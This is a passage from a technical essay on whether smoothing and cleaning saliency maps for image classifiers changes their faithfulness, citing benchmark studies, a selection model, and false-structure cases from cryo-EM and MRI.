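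Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, offer a way to measure this. They subtract a random change $I$ from the image and compare the drop in score that the map $m$ predicts with the drop that occurs:

$$\text{INFD}(m) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot m - (S_c(x) - S_c(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

For the rippled score and a change of 0.5, the plain gradient has an infidelity of about 25 and the smoothed gradient about 0.0007. For a change of 0.001, the order reverses, because the score falls by 0.011, as the plain gradient predicts, while the smoothed gradient predicts 0.001. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that as changes to single pixels shrink towards zero, the best map is the plain gradient. For larger and more varied changes, the best map is a kind of smoothed Integrated Gradients. In most of their experiments, moderate smoothing lowered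 infidelity and also made the maps more stable when the image changed slightly.

Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map that never changes is perfectly stable. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) derives a limit on how much a SmoothGrad map can change between nearby images. The limit shrinks as $1/\sigma^2$, so doubling the noise level $\sigma$ cuts it to a quarter, whether or not the map still describes the network. Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found that stronger smoothing makes maps more consistent between networks trained on different samples but takes them further from the plain gradient. Ye counts that distance as lost faithfulness, which is right for tiny changes to the image but wrong for the rippled score with a change of 0.5.

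The opposing view is that the speckle often reflects how the network behaves. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. Methods that smooth the map therefore explain a surrogate instead of the network itself, and Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap".

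### What averaging cancels

Suppose a network's score is $|x_1 - x_2| + 0.5\,x_3$, which depends on the contrast between two neighbouring pixels and the brightness of a third. If the first pixel is 0.5 and the second is 0.4, the gradient is $(1, -1, 0.5)$. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the second pixel is brighter than the first in about a third of the copies, which reverses the sign of both their gradients. The average is $(0.36, -0.36, 0.5)$, so SmoothGrad ranks the third pixel first, even though the network is twice as sensitive to each of the other two on every copy.

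With $\sigma = 0.10$, the first two averages would be 0.52 and −0.52, and the original order would stay the same. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20%, so in this example noise levels within the recommended range can produce either ranking.

SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad, which takes their variance across the copies, avoid this cancellation:

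| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so SmoothGrad-Squared is the squared SmoothGrad score plus the VarGrad score. VarGrad measures the fluctuation that SmoothGrad averages away. But it gives a score of zero to any pixel whose gradient never changes, so its map for a linear model would be empty.

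SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad far outperformed random deletion in the remove-and-retrain test, ROAR. With 90% of the pixels deleted from ImageNet photographs, Hooker and colleagues measured 11.09% accuracy for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% for VarGrad, against 63.53% for random deletion. Even with only 10% of the pixels removed from bird photographs, accuracy was 42.88% with SmoothGrad-Squared and 41.71% with VarGrad, against 60.11% with random deletion. Squaring alone had helped only slightly, so the gain came from combining it with many noisy copies.

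Hooker and colleagues observed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. The more concentrated maps did far better, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that clean maps are unfaithful. The result also suggests that the gradient's fluctuation carries information about which parts of the image the network uses, even where the gradient's sign is useless.

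The size of the advantage is less certain. ROAR favors connected deletions even when they are random, as Song and colleagues showed with rectangles, and neither of Hooker and colleagues' controls removes a solid region. In their reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and deletes the rest, SmoothGrad-Squared showed no advantage. With 10% of the pixels kept on ImageNet, accuracy was 63.25% for SmoothGrad-Squared, 63.60% for random pixels and 67.63% for the plain gradient, where higher is better. Hooker and colleagues think this test distinguishes poorly between methods because most score alike. A solid patch also shows less of the scene than scattered pixels do, so the shape of the deletion probably affects both tests.

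Hooker and colleagues describe SmoothGrad-Squared as an unpublished variant that was the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code. Anyone who ran that code with its default settings got a different method from the one in the SmoothGrad paper, and it performed much better on ROAR.

### Networks whose gradients are already clean

Changing the network can also produce a cleaner map. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly despite small alterations chosen to cause mistakes. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found that the plain gradients of these robust networks trace visible structures, such as the outline of a goblet. Since these maps are not smoothed, their cleanness reflects how the network behaves. The robust networks were also less accurate on ordinary photographs. A robust ResNet-50 scored 56.25% on ImageNet, compared with 75.59% for a standard one.

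Bansal and colleagues then smoothed the maps of the standard network and compared them with the unsmoothed maps of the robust one. Using more noisy copies made the two sets of maps up to 1.4 times as similar on average. Guided Backpropagation also raised the similarity, from 0.239 to 0.377. The researchers warn that cleaning can make one network's explanation resemble another's.

This is a fair warning about telling networks apart by eye, but it doesn't prove the smoothed maps are wrong. Both networks classified all 1,735 test images correctly, so they may share some broad features. Any two maps also tend to become more alike when one loses random error.

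Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined robust training with smoothing inside the network. They begin with a network of one layer, $S(x) = H(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. Between two nearby images, only the factor $H'$ changes. It changes by at most its steepest rate of change, $\sup|H''|$, times the distance $|w\cdot(x'-x)|$, which is itself at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x'-x\rVert$. Therefore

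$$\lVert \nabla S(x') - \nabla S(x)\rVert \;\le\; \sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

A network with less curvature has a steadier gradient. The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so the bound doesn't apply directly to ordinary image networks, but it gives a reason to try smoothing the network itself.

They did this by adding a small block after the first stage of the network. The block blurs each feature map with a 3-by-3 filter, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. They compared three versions of each network on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). These are the results for plain gradient maps, with faithfulness measured by ROAD, where a higher score means that deleting the top-ranked pixels did more damage:

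| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: accuracy (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| ROAD score | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| ROAD score | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette: accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
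| ROAD score | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The maps became much more concentrated but hardly more faithful on Fashion-MNIST, while on ImageNette they became more faithful with little change in concentration. With Integrated Gradients, moving from the ordinary to the smoothed robust network raised the ROAD score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.38 on ImageNette, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST. These modest differences are hard to interpret because they compare different networks. A network that is more sensitive to altered pixels will degrade more whichever pixels are removed, and Bhusal and colleagues do not report the random-deletion score for each network that would correct for this.

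They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without telling them which network produced each map. Average agreement with the statement "I trust the model's classification" rose from 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary networks to 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 when smoothing was added. Ratings of whether the map gave enough information rose from 2.08 to 2.99 and then 3.33. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed robust network's map as the easiest to understand and 15% chose the ordinary network's. Students complained that the ordinary maps were "too noisy".

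Yet on ordinary test images the smoothed robust networks made about twice as many errors as the ordinary ones, 19.7% against 10.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 19.2% against 9.1% on CIFAR-10. The extra trust was deserved in one respect, since accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST rose from 9.5% to 66.8%. But a gradient map of a shirt doesn't show how well its network would withstand an attack. The students seem to have responded to how the maps looked, and the change in trust was far larger than any change in measured faithfulness.

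In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) found no consistent link between robustness and faithfulness. They compared an ordinary network, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents uncertainty in its weights. The deletion and insertion tests gave conflicting results. On all three networks, Grad-CAM scored best of six methods on insertion but worse than random on deletion.

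They therefore devised a test that repeatedly adds a faint copy of the map to the image and measures how quickly accuracy falls. Only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise. No one type of network had the most faithful maps across all methods and datasets, although the Bayesian network did best with the plain gradient. The test favours the gradient almost by construction, because the gradient is the direction in which the output changes fastest for small steps. The results are therefore better evidence about the networks than about how the methods rank.

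### Training the map to look right

Explanation-guided learning uses the map's appearance as a training target. Engineers mark the part of each image that should matter, and training penalises the network when its map highlights areas outside that part. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested whether this changes what the network uses or only what the map shows. The training target was plausibility, measured as the share of the map's importance that falls on the object. Plausibility overlaps with crispness but isn't the same.

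One study used pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds, with an added shortcut that often gave away the answer: a coloured square in the corner, a matching background or a colour cast over the whole image. Some networks were trained with a penalty on their maps. Others also trained on images of the clothing alone. Penalising the maps raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less.

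To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance, then in reverse order, and compared how long the original prediction lasted. The faithfulness scores tracked neither plausibility nor robustness. In one case, the background matched the label 95% of the time. Training on the clothing alone made the network rely more on the clothing and improved its accuracy when the background shortcut was absent, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods.

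In another case, the shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, and the team combined all their training methods. The network relied more on the clothing and the maps highlighted the clothing more, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps shifted more than the network did, so they understated how much the network still depended on the square. The original maps could be highly faithful even though they highlighted a meaningless square, because the network was using it.

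These results come from artificial images, and the removal test replaces pixels without retraining the network. Faithfulness also improved more often with a vision transformer. Even so, the results show that a map can move towards the right answer faster than the network it describes does. Dembinsky and colleagues also had to choose settings for the six explanation methods, and did so "by manual inspection of representative examples".

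### The most concentrated video maps

A method can also produce clean maps by following the network's computation closely. *READ* aims to do this for VideoMamba, a model that reads a clip one patch at a time and updates a running memory with each patch. READ splits the final memory into each patch's contribution. This split is exact within each layer, but adding the contributions across layers is an approximation.

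The table gives its results on Kinetics-400, a set of human action clips. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve when the top-ranked cells are restored, minus the area when they are deleted.

| Method | Cells holding half the total score | Contiguity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed central blob | 36.4% | 1.00 | 0.053 |
| Layer-CAM | 17.3% | 0.72 | 0.258 |
| Integrated Gradients | 12.2% | 0.45 | 0.245 |
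| MambaLRP | 8.6% | 0.81 | 0.547 |
| READ | 2.8% | 0.86 | 0.452 |

READ's maps were the most concentrated and came second in faithfulness. MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this kind of network, scored higher on the combined test for every dataset and model size, though READ ranked whole frames better on two of the three datasets with the two larger models. Choosing the most concentrated map here would have worked better than choosing a method at random, but choosing the most contiguous map would have selected the blob, which ignores both the model and the video.

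The *READ* paper also varied the strength of one of its cleaning steps. When different layers give a cell opposing evidence, the total is small, and this step shrinks it further. This helps make the maps sparse, but a cell with conflicting evidence then looks much like one with no evidence. The best strength depended on the test. A weaker setting usually scored higher when the test replaced deleted cells with an average value. When the test removed the cells from the sequence, the weaker setting was better at ranking frames but worse at ranking regions.

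Before VideoMamba updates its memory, it mixes each patch with its neighbours, which shifts the map slightly. READ also returns the credit to the original patches using the network's own mixing weights, which improved faithfulness. Spreading the credit more widely with a Gaussian blur made the scores steadily worse, so the improvement came from undoing a known distortion, not from smoothing.

### What decides whether cleaning helps

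Cleaning is most likely to help when it uses new information about the network, either by running the network on more inputs or by correcting a distortion whose source is known. The variation it removes must also be too fine to matter for the question being asked. Averaging the rippled score is right for learning what happens when a pixel goes dark, but wrong for learning how an attacker could exploit an invisible change. The noise added to the copies must be small enough that the network responds to them much as it does to the original.

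Some cleaning doesn't change a map's faithfulness as most tests measure it. Squaring the pixel scores $(1, 2, 5)$ gives $(1, 4, 25)$, which raises the Gini index from 0.33 to 0.53 but keeps the pixels in the same order. Any test that deletes pixels in that order will give both maps the same result. A viewer would see a much crisper picture and might reasonably, but wrongly, think the method had improved.

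Cleaning a map does harm when it removes detail the network depends on, such as the contrast between two pixels, or when it hides evidence against the class. Retraining the network to be robust also produces a clean gradient map, but that map describes the retrained network. It explains the system in use only if a company deploys the retrained network, which is less accurate on ordinary images, instead of the original.

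## How much faithfulness can be lost by choosing on appearance?

A simple model gives a sense of how much picking the crispest map could help or hurt. It is only an illustration, because it assumes values for the correlation between crispness and faithfulness, which nobody has measured well.

Take all the variants someone might try on one network and one image. Rescale their crispness $C$ and faithfulness $F$ so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$. Then

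$$F = rC + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

where $E$ is the part of faithfulness that appearance doesn't reveal. $E$ is independent of $C$, so choosing on appearance leaves its average at zero. The highest $C$ among $n$ independent variants averages $m(n)$, the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Compared with a random choice, picking the crispest variant therefore changes expected faithfulness by

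$$\Delta = r\,m(n)$$

Suppose an analyst makes SmoothGrad maps with two display modes, two capping rules and five noise levels. That gives 20 variants, and $m(20)$ is about 1.87. The table shows the expected gain or loss in faithfulness, in standard deviations, for 5, 20 and 50 variants.

| Basis for the choice | 5 variants | 20 variants | 50 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, $r = -0.3$ | −0.35 | −0.56 | −0.67 |
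| Appearance, $r = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Appearance, $r = 0.5$ | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| A test that correlates 0.7 with faithfulness | 0.81 | 1.31 | 1.57 |

With $r = -0.3$ and 20 variants, the chosen map would be less faithful than average about 72% of the time. The number of variants matters less than the correlation, since going from 5 to 50 variants less than doubles the effect. If $r$ is 0.5, choosing by eye works well, though the test still works better. But if the test correlated only 0.3 with faithfulness, it would gain just 0.56, and choosing by eye would work better.

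### Where the model breaks down

The correlation can be positive within each family of methods and negative across families. Take three variants from each of two families, with made-up scores:

| Family | Crispness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed gradients | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Methods that partly copy the photograph | 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each family, the crisper map is always more faithful. Across all six maps, however, crispness and faithfulness have a correlation of −0.76, because the methods that copy the photograph tend to produce crisper but less faithful maps. An analyst who chooses the crispest smoothed-gradient map gets a faithfulness of 7, above that family's average of 6. With the other family included, the crispest map has a faithfulness of 3, below the overall average of 4. An analyst who learned to choose the crispest map while tuning one method can therefore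 choose badly when comparing methods.

The normal model also overestimates this loss, predicting about 2.1 points when the actual loss is 1, because two separate clusters are far from a normal distribution.

A curved relationship is worse because the model can miss the loss completely. Suppose that five increasing amounts of smoothing give crispness 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and faithfulness 1, 3, 4, 3 and 1. The correlation is zero, so the model predicts no loss, but the crispest map has a faithfulness of 1, compared with an average of 2.4.

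The analyst's 20 variants also aren't really independent. Neighbouring noise levels produce similar maps, and a cap changes how a map looks but hardly changes the ranking of its pixels. If the 20 variants are equivalent to only five independent ones, the loss at $r = -0.3$ falls from 0.56 to 0.35.

### Estimating the correlation

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring $r$ in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They had 24 people rate explanations of 1,000 images from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how easy each explanation was to understand. The researchers also scored the saliency maps for faithfulness by altering pixels with the filling method from ROAD, the remove-and-debias test.

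Across individual maps, ease of understanding and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.035. In the model, picking the easiest to understand of 20 maps would then improve faithfulness by only 0.07 standard deviations over picking at random. But the correlation was calculated across maps of different images and networks, whereas an analyst chooses between maps of the same decision.

The averages for each method give a very different result, a correlation of about −0.89 between ease of understanding and faithfulness across 13 methods applied to one network, ResNet-50. People found FullGrad and Deep Feature Factorization the easiest to understand (3.86 each), and these tied for the lowest faithfulness score, 0.11. They found LIME the hardest (3.21), and it had the highest faithfulness score, 0.15.

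Rounding alone could change this correlation a good deal, because 11 of the 13 methods scored either 0.11 or 0.12. Choosing the easiest method would lower faithfulness by about 1.1 standard deviations, which here is only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A loss in standard deviations matters only if the variants differ much in faithfulness.

Pooling the averages from three networks turns the correlation positive, at about 0.42. ResNet-50 had higher ratings and faithfulness scores than the other two networks, which outweighs the negative relationship among the methods tested on it. The pooled figure doesn't help someone who has to explain a single network.

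Ease of understanding also differs from crispness. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured the maps' concentration with the Gini index, and people rated the more concentrated maps slightly harder to understand (a correlation of −0.08). If we replace the ratings with the Gini index, the correlation with faithfulness across the 13 methods is about −0.44, but leaving out LIME alone changes it to +0.44.

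A larger benchmark, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), ranked 17 methods on 20 metrics. For images, a method's average ranks for concentration and faithfulness are almost uncorrelated. LRP produced the most concentrated maps but did poorly on faithfulness. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, produced the least concentrated and was among the most faithful. Adding SmoothGrad made maps more concentrated without substantially improving their faithfulness.

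The concentration metrics miss much of what makes a map look clean, though. They treat every pixel separately, so they rate Grad-CAM's smooth patches as complex, even though Klein and colleagues thought these maps looked less noisy than most.

They also tuned the methods' settings "qualitatively", which they describe as a common way to avoid biasing the metric scores. The rankings of the top five methods held up under other reasonable settings. But if the tuning favoured clean maps, the benchmark compares variants already selected by eye, so it can't show how that selection affected faithfulness.

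Other studies have parts of the design needed to answer this question. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) measured both the Gini index and faithfulness, but for only two methods on increasingly pruned networks, so the variation was mainly in the network. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith et al., 2025) compared user ratings, user performance and metrics for three methods, too few to estimate a correlation. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) proposed a measure of sparsity and acknowledged that only an experiment with people could show whether sparsity matters for interpretability.

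The missing experiment would start with networks whose important pixels are known, such as those with planted cues or hand-set weights. For each image, researchers would produce every variant of the map that a user might plausibly try, including some made without the model. People would then pick the map that looks best, without knowing the right answer. The difference between the chosen map's faithfulness and the average for all of that image's variants would give $\Delta$ directly, without assuming that the variants follow a normal distribution. Researchers would have to measure $\Delta$ both within each family of methods and across all of them, since the two results could have opposite signs.

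### Choosing by a metric instead

An analyst could rank the variants by a faithfulness test instead of by appearance. The model's value of 0.7 may be too high for such tests. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that faithfulness metrics can be statistically unreliable and inconsistent when applied to individual maps. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) included three dummy methods in its comparison, and no faithfulness metric reliably ranked them last.

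Unreliable tests also make $r$ harder to measure. Suppose the true correlation between appearance and faithfulness is −0.3, and a test correlates 0.7 with faithfulness and makes errors unrelated to appearance. Appearance will then correlate only −0.21 with the test scores, so the harm will look smaller than it is. If the test gives higher scores to connected regions, as ROAR and ROAD do, the estimate could even be positive.

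Choosing by a metric also creates a selection pressure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. If researchers keep the variants that score best on a deletion test, they favour whatever raises that score, whether that is faithfulness or a quirk of the test.

Researchers can also search through the settings of the test itself. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) listed settings that other researchers had already used for a common deletion test: three sizes for the group of pixels deleted at each step, three ways to replace the pixels, and scores with or without normalisation. These give 18 combinations, any of which would look normal in a paper.

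They then looked for combinations that favoured a particular method. On handwritten digits, the plain gradient scored 20.23 and LRP 25.19 (lower is better) when noise replaced the deleted pixels. When blurring replaced them, LRP scored 19.31 and the plain gradient 22.96. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods they tested come first. On ImageNet, the plain gradient stayed ahead in all their attempts, though sometimes barely.

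A reader who sees only the winning combination can't tell that others were tried. Under the selection model, if the settings shift a method's standing only at random, the best of 18 independent settings will still put it about 1.8 standard deviations above its own average. A researcher who tries several settings and keeps the one that "works" gets the same benefit, even without intending to.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every acceptable combination and averaging the ranks. This leaves far fewer choices to make, but it takes far more computation, and someone still has to decide which combinations are acceptable. Over four datasets, LRP and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, ranked slightly above the plain gradient, but results varied widely between settings.

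Choosing by a metric doesn't always backfire. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searched directly for the explanations that scored best on its target metrics. These explanations also did well on three of four other metrics, so the search had found more than a quirk of the target, though random explanations did better on the fourth. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) is less encouraging. Because a text with words removed is easy to tell from an intact one, it could give models one behaviour for the masked texts used in the tests and another for ordinary inputs. It concluded that the metrics were no longer useful once someone had optimised for them.

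### A map built to win the insertion test

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) did the same for saliency maps and then examined the network's internals. It used the insertion test, which adds pixels in ranked order and averages the network's probability for the class.

Their method adjusts the map itself until the score is as high as possible. It looks for the best 10% of the image to keep, then the best 30%, and so on up to 90%, with each selection containing the one before. The map is the average of these selections. On ImageNet, these maps scored 0.729 with VGG-16 and 0.849 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best established methods.

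To see how the network produced these scores, Zhang and McMillan took each intact photograph and switched off channels near the end of the network, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the probability had fallen by half. Those channels had supported the original prediction. They then repeated the insertion test with the same channels switched off and computed

$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the channels on}}$$

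If a map points to the evidence the network originally used, its score should fall sharply and $\rho$ should be low. For all established methods, $\rho$ was between 0.33 and 0.46. For the optimised maps, it was 0.793 with VGG-16 and 0.822 with ResNet-50. Switching off the same number of random channels hardly affected any method, so the drop depended on which channels were switched off.

The optimised maps led the model to the same answer by a different route, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. Even with an all-black image, the method made ResNet-50 predict the requested class for 97.1% of the classes they tried, by blending black with the neutral colour that replaces missing pixels.

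In the normal model, searching more candidates always helps if the test correlates positively with faithfulness, because $m(n)$ keeps growing. The insertion result shows how this can fail. High scores didn't come with rerouting among ordinary methods, but they did when a search over tens of thousands of pixel weights pushed scores far beyond the ordinary range. Picking the best of 20 existing maps is a much weaker search, so this experiment gives no reason to expect rerouting there.

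The measure $\rho$ also has weaknesses. Switching off channels can put a network into unnatural states, and Zhang and McMillan give no threshold at which a map becomes unfaithful. A similar check on a vision transformer gave 0.453 for the optimised maps and 0.467 for a version of LRP not optimised for insertion. Zhang and McMillan tested only simple replacements for missing pixels, and acknowledge that ROAD's less visible filling might limit the problem.

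Checking a second metric would have revealed the problem on ImageNet, where the optimised maps had the worst deletion scores of any method. Looking at the maps would also have revealed it, because they were fragmented and noisy. In a sample of 100 images, the largest connected piece held only 2.4% of the top-ranked pixels.

Zhang and McMillan then added a filter that blocks any change to the map that would push the network's internal activity further from its state on the original photograph. With the strictest version, the largest piece held 75.7% of the top-ranked pixels and $\rho$ fell to 0.360 on VGG-16. The insertion score, 0.512, was still higher than that of every established method. In this family, the cleaner maps were also more faithful, so choosing by eye would have worked better than choosing by the insertion score. But choosing by eye would not have been enough, because another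 version of the filter also gave coherent maps on VGG-16 and could still produce the requested class from a black image for 95.2% of classes.

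## When has image enhancement misled other fields?

Nobody has a correct saliency map of an ordinary network to check others against, so a false feature can go unnoticed indefinitely. Biologists, radiologists and astronomers also rely on heavily processed images, but they can sometimes check them against a better measurement of the same object, such as a complete scan or a longer exposure. They have caught several false features this way and traced their causes.

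### A face in pure noise

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) is used to determine the shapes of proteins from pictures of frozen samples. Each picture is mostly noise, and the proteins lie at unknown positions and angles. Researchers therefore align many pictures with a reference image and average them, hoping the noise will cancel out and the protein will remain.

In a well-known experiment, Shatsky and colleagues took 1,000 images of pure noise, aligned each one with a photograph of Albert Einstein and averaged them. Einstein's face appeared, although none of the images contained it. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, an interview with the structural biologist Helen Saibil, reprints the picture from their 2009 paper.

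To see why, suppose the reference is a row of five pixels, $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$. For each noise image, the computer tries all five shifts, wrapping pixels that leave one end around to the other, and keeps the version that best matches the reference. This is the version with its brightest pixel in the middle.

| Noise image | As recorded | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.3, −1.1, 0.2, 1.4, −0.5) | (−1.1, 0.2, 1.4, −0.5, 0.3) |
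| Second | (1.2, −0.4, 0.6, −0.9, −0.2) | (−0.9, −0.2, 1.2, −0.4, 0.6) |
| Third | (−0.7, 1.0, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6) | (−0.6, −0.7, 1.0, −0.3, 0.1) |
| Average | (0.27, −0.17, 0.17, 0.20, −0.43) | (−0.87, −0.23, 1.20, −0.40, 0.33) |

With more images, the average of the recorded rows would shrink towards zero, but the aligned average would not. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the middle pixel of the aligned average settles at about 1.16 and the others at about −0.29. The value 1.16 is $m(5)$, the expected maximum of five random draws, which also gave the effect of picking the crispest of five variants. Alignment picks the best of five shifts for every image, and averaging then cancels the random scatter but not the effect of that selection.

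Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, worked out what happens with a more complicated reference. Let $x$ be a reference with $d$ pixels, scaled to length 1, let $n_1, \dots, n_M$ be the noise images, and let $\mathcal{T}_\ell$ shift an image by $\ell$ pixels. The procedure computes

$$\hat{R}_i = \arg\max_{\ell}\,\langle n_i, \mathcal{T}_\ell x\rangle, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathcal{T}_{-\hat{R}_i}\,n_i$$

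Any picture is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Contours and edges depend mainly on the phases. Balanov and colleagues prove that as $M$ grows, every phase of the average $\hat{x}$ converges to the corresponding phase of the reference, with a mean squared error that falls in proportion to $1/M$. The magnitudes converge to values above zero but need not match those of the reference, so the average reproduces the reference's outlines without being an exact copy.

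For very large images, $\hat{x}$ can become a scaled copy of the reference $x$. If no single wave dominates the reference and a few other technical conditions hold, $\hat{x}$ approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\log d}\;x$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The scaling factor grows with $d$ because a larger image has more possible shifts to choose from.

These results assume that the noise is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel, and that the reference contains waves of every frequency. In simulations with one kind of correlated noise, the phases stopped converging. But Balanov and colleagues prove that the average stays positively correlated with the reference under much more general noise, so it still somewhat resembles the reference.

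A weak real signal doesn't necessarily help. Yin and Ling (2026) studied a related alignment problem in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*. They found that when the reference is rich enough, a weak signal of strength $\eta$ changes the average by an amount of order $\eta^2$, so a signal a tenth as strong has roughly a hundredth of the effect. They also point out that averaging more observations can make the false structure more stable without removing the bias. Smoothed saliency maps can likewise be stable without being faithful.

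False structure can also arise when software selects which parts of the microscope's pictures to average. The software searches for patches that may contain a particle, often by comparing them with a template. *Structure from Noise* (2025) ran such a search on pure noise and found that the selected patches led to false structure. Balanov and colleagues note that averages of selected patches can resemble the template even more closely than averages of aligned noise. Selecting patches is more like choosing among saliency maps than alignment is, because it doesn't change the patches it keeps.

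### The disputed HIV structure

In May 2013, Mao and colleagues published a structure of the HIV trimer, the protein the virus uses to attach to human cells. They claimed a resolution of about 6 ångströms (Å), or 0.6 billionths of a metre. Several structural biologists objected that the images might contain only noise, and Mao and colleagues defended their work in a published reply.

Later that year, three papers from other researchers reported structures that were similar to each other and contradicted the earlier model. Grant writes in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work* that the disputed model had a cavity at its centre, where the new ones had a spike surrounded by three helices. Some scientists called for a retraction.

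The later structures showed that the model was probably wrong, but not why. After the image data became public, Heymann tested the model directly in *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions* (2015). He aligned samples of the HIV images with the published model and compared the results with reconstructions from equal numbers of computer-generated noise images. Images that contain the protein should produce better reconstructions than noise.

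They did so only with fewer than about 100 images, which Heymann suggests may reflect a difference in the frequency content of the two kinds of image. With more images, the estimated resolutions followed those for noise. With 100,000 images, the curve used to estimate resolution was indistinguishable from the one for pure noise, and both were consistent with the claimed 6 Å.

The resolution estimate measures agreement between two reconstructions made from separate halves of the data. It fails when both halves have been matched to the same detailed reference, because the reference can make them agree. Heymann therefore also aligned the HIV images using only features coarser than 20 Å. If the images showed a real particle, aligning its coarse features would also align the finer ones. The reconstruction's resolution got no better than 18 Å, even with many images.

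He grants that a better algorithm might find something in the images, but thinks it highly unlikely. His test used the images Mao and colleagues selected and the model they built from them, which should have made a match easy to find.

Heymann ran the same test on two well-accepted structures, hemocyanin (a large protein from a sea snail) and the shell of a virus that infects marine bacteria. The real images gave much better resolution than the same number of noise images or blank patches from the same micrographs. Researchers had aligned and averaged these images too, so aggressive processing can give a trustworthy picture if the data contain the structure. But both particles are easy cases because they are very large and symmetrical. In Heymann's simulations, the results gradually approached those for noise as the signal weakened, and he found no universal point at which a reconstruction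 stops being valid.

Other checks could also have exposed the problem. Researchers can process two halves of the data separately from the start, each with a very blurry reference. In *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (2013), Chen, McMullan and colleagues proposed replacing the fine detail in the images with noise and seeing whether the software still reports fine detail. They noticed that researchers were reluctant to use the two main existing safeguards because these gave lower resolution estimates, so in this case the preference for impressive images also discouraged the use of checks.

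### Anatomy that was not in the scan

An MRI scanner measures the waves that make up an image, one line of frequencies at a time. Skipping lines shortens the scan but leaves part of the image undetermined. If a scanner measured only the sum of two pixels and got 10, the values $(5, 5)$ and $(9, 1)$ would fit equally well. A neural network trained on complete scans can choose whichever looks more likely, but no measurement from the shortened scan supports the choice.

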